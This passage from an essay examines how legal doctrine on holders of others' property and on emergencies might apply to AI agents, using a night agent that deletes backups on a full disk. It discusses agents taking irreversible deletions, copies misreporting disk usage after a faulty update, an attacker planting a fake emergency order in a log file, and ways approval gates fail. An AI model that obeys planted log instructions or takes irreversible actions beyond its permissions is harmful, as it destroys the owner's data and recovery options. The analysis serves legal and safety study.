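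So in the disk example, the night manager's possible liability can't simply pass to the agent. Somebody has to decide whether the shop, the company that set up the agent or the company that trained the model pays for the lost backups. The cases on holders can't settle this. They also concern physical goods, and a court might not treat a database the same way.

### A thousand full disks

Courts deal with one owner, one holder and one set of goods at a time, but Kolt notes that an operator can run as many copies of an AI system as it wants. Suppose 1,000 shops use the same agent, and a faulty update makes it report that half-empty disks are nearly full. A thousand night managers would look into it in different ways and many would notice the mistake, whereas the copies of the agent would probably all make the same mistake within minutes of each other.

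Excusing a reasonable mistake makes sense when one gamekeeper burns one strip of heather, but it is harder to justify when a single cause leads to a thousand deletions. No single shop's case would look especially bad, so a court that considered them one at a time might miss the real failure, which was releasing the update without enough testing.

Scale also has an advantage, because a developer can test an agent in a thousand simulations of a full disk before any shop uses it, and then correct every copy at once, which nobody could do with fur dealers. Desai and Riedl see this ability to test software as one of the main benefits of approaching the problem through computer science.

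Blycha and colleagues are less confident that a responsible person can keep up. They argue that humans learn from penalties, but that penalizing a person comes after the agent has acted and has not been shown to affect what the agent does next. They propose attaching legal terms to each agent, which software would check whenever the agent acts, so that a responsible person could make some judgements in advance. The shop's terms might let the agent spend up to $50 on storage and forbid it from deleting any backup that has no copy. Such terms would have solved the night agent's problem, but only if the owner had thought about full disks beforehand. Blycha and colleagues were still running simulations of their system when they published the proposal.

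### Is there really an emergency?

The legal rules allow for reasonable but mistaken beliefs, so a night manager who misread the disk gauge could still have acted lawfully. That test is harder to apply to software because, as Kolt observes, establishing what an AI agent "knows" is still an open scientific question. A court could instead ask what a careful person would have done with the same readings.

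That might be too lenient. A tired person at one in the morning can check only a few things. An agent with three hours to spare can measure the disk every minute, look for unused space on every machine the shop owns and try moving one small file to see whether it works. If its own copying is filling the disk, it can stop. An agent that overlooked a milder option would have less excuse than a person, so the standard of reasonableness might require nearly as much of it as the strict rule does.

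An attacker could also fake the emergency, for example by planting a warning in a log file that the server is about to fail and the agent must delete the backups at once. If agents had special powers in an emergency, attackers would have a good reason to fake one. Chief Justice Eyre similarly worried that paying the finders of drifting timber might encourage people to set it adrift.

The night manager would probably be suspicious of an order in a log file to delete backups. An agent may not be, and it may act before anyone can stop it. An approval gate offers some protection, because the software checks the deletion whatever the agent believes about the danger. But *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of how AI agents fail, describes several ways approval can fail. The agent may skip the step, the step may be missing for the one operation that matters, or the person may approve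 everything without reading it.

The same study notes that an action can remove what is needed to reverse it. Deleting the backups could do this, and could also make the agent's later mistakes permanent. If the agent damaged the database an hour later while trying to fix the disk, the shop would have no earlier copy to restore. If the agent instead moved the logs to the spare disk and the alarm proved false, the owner would only have to move them back at nine.
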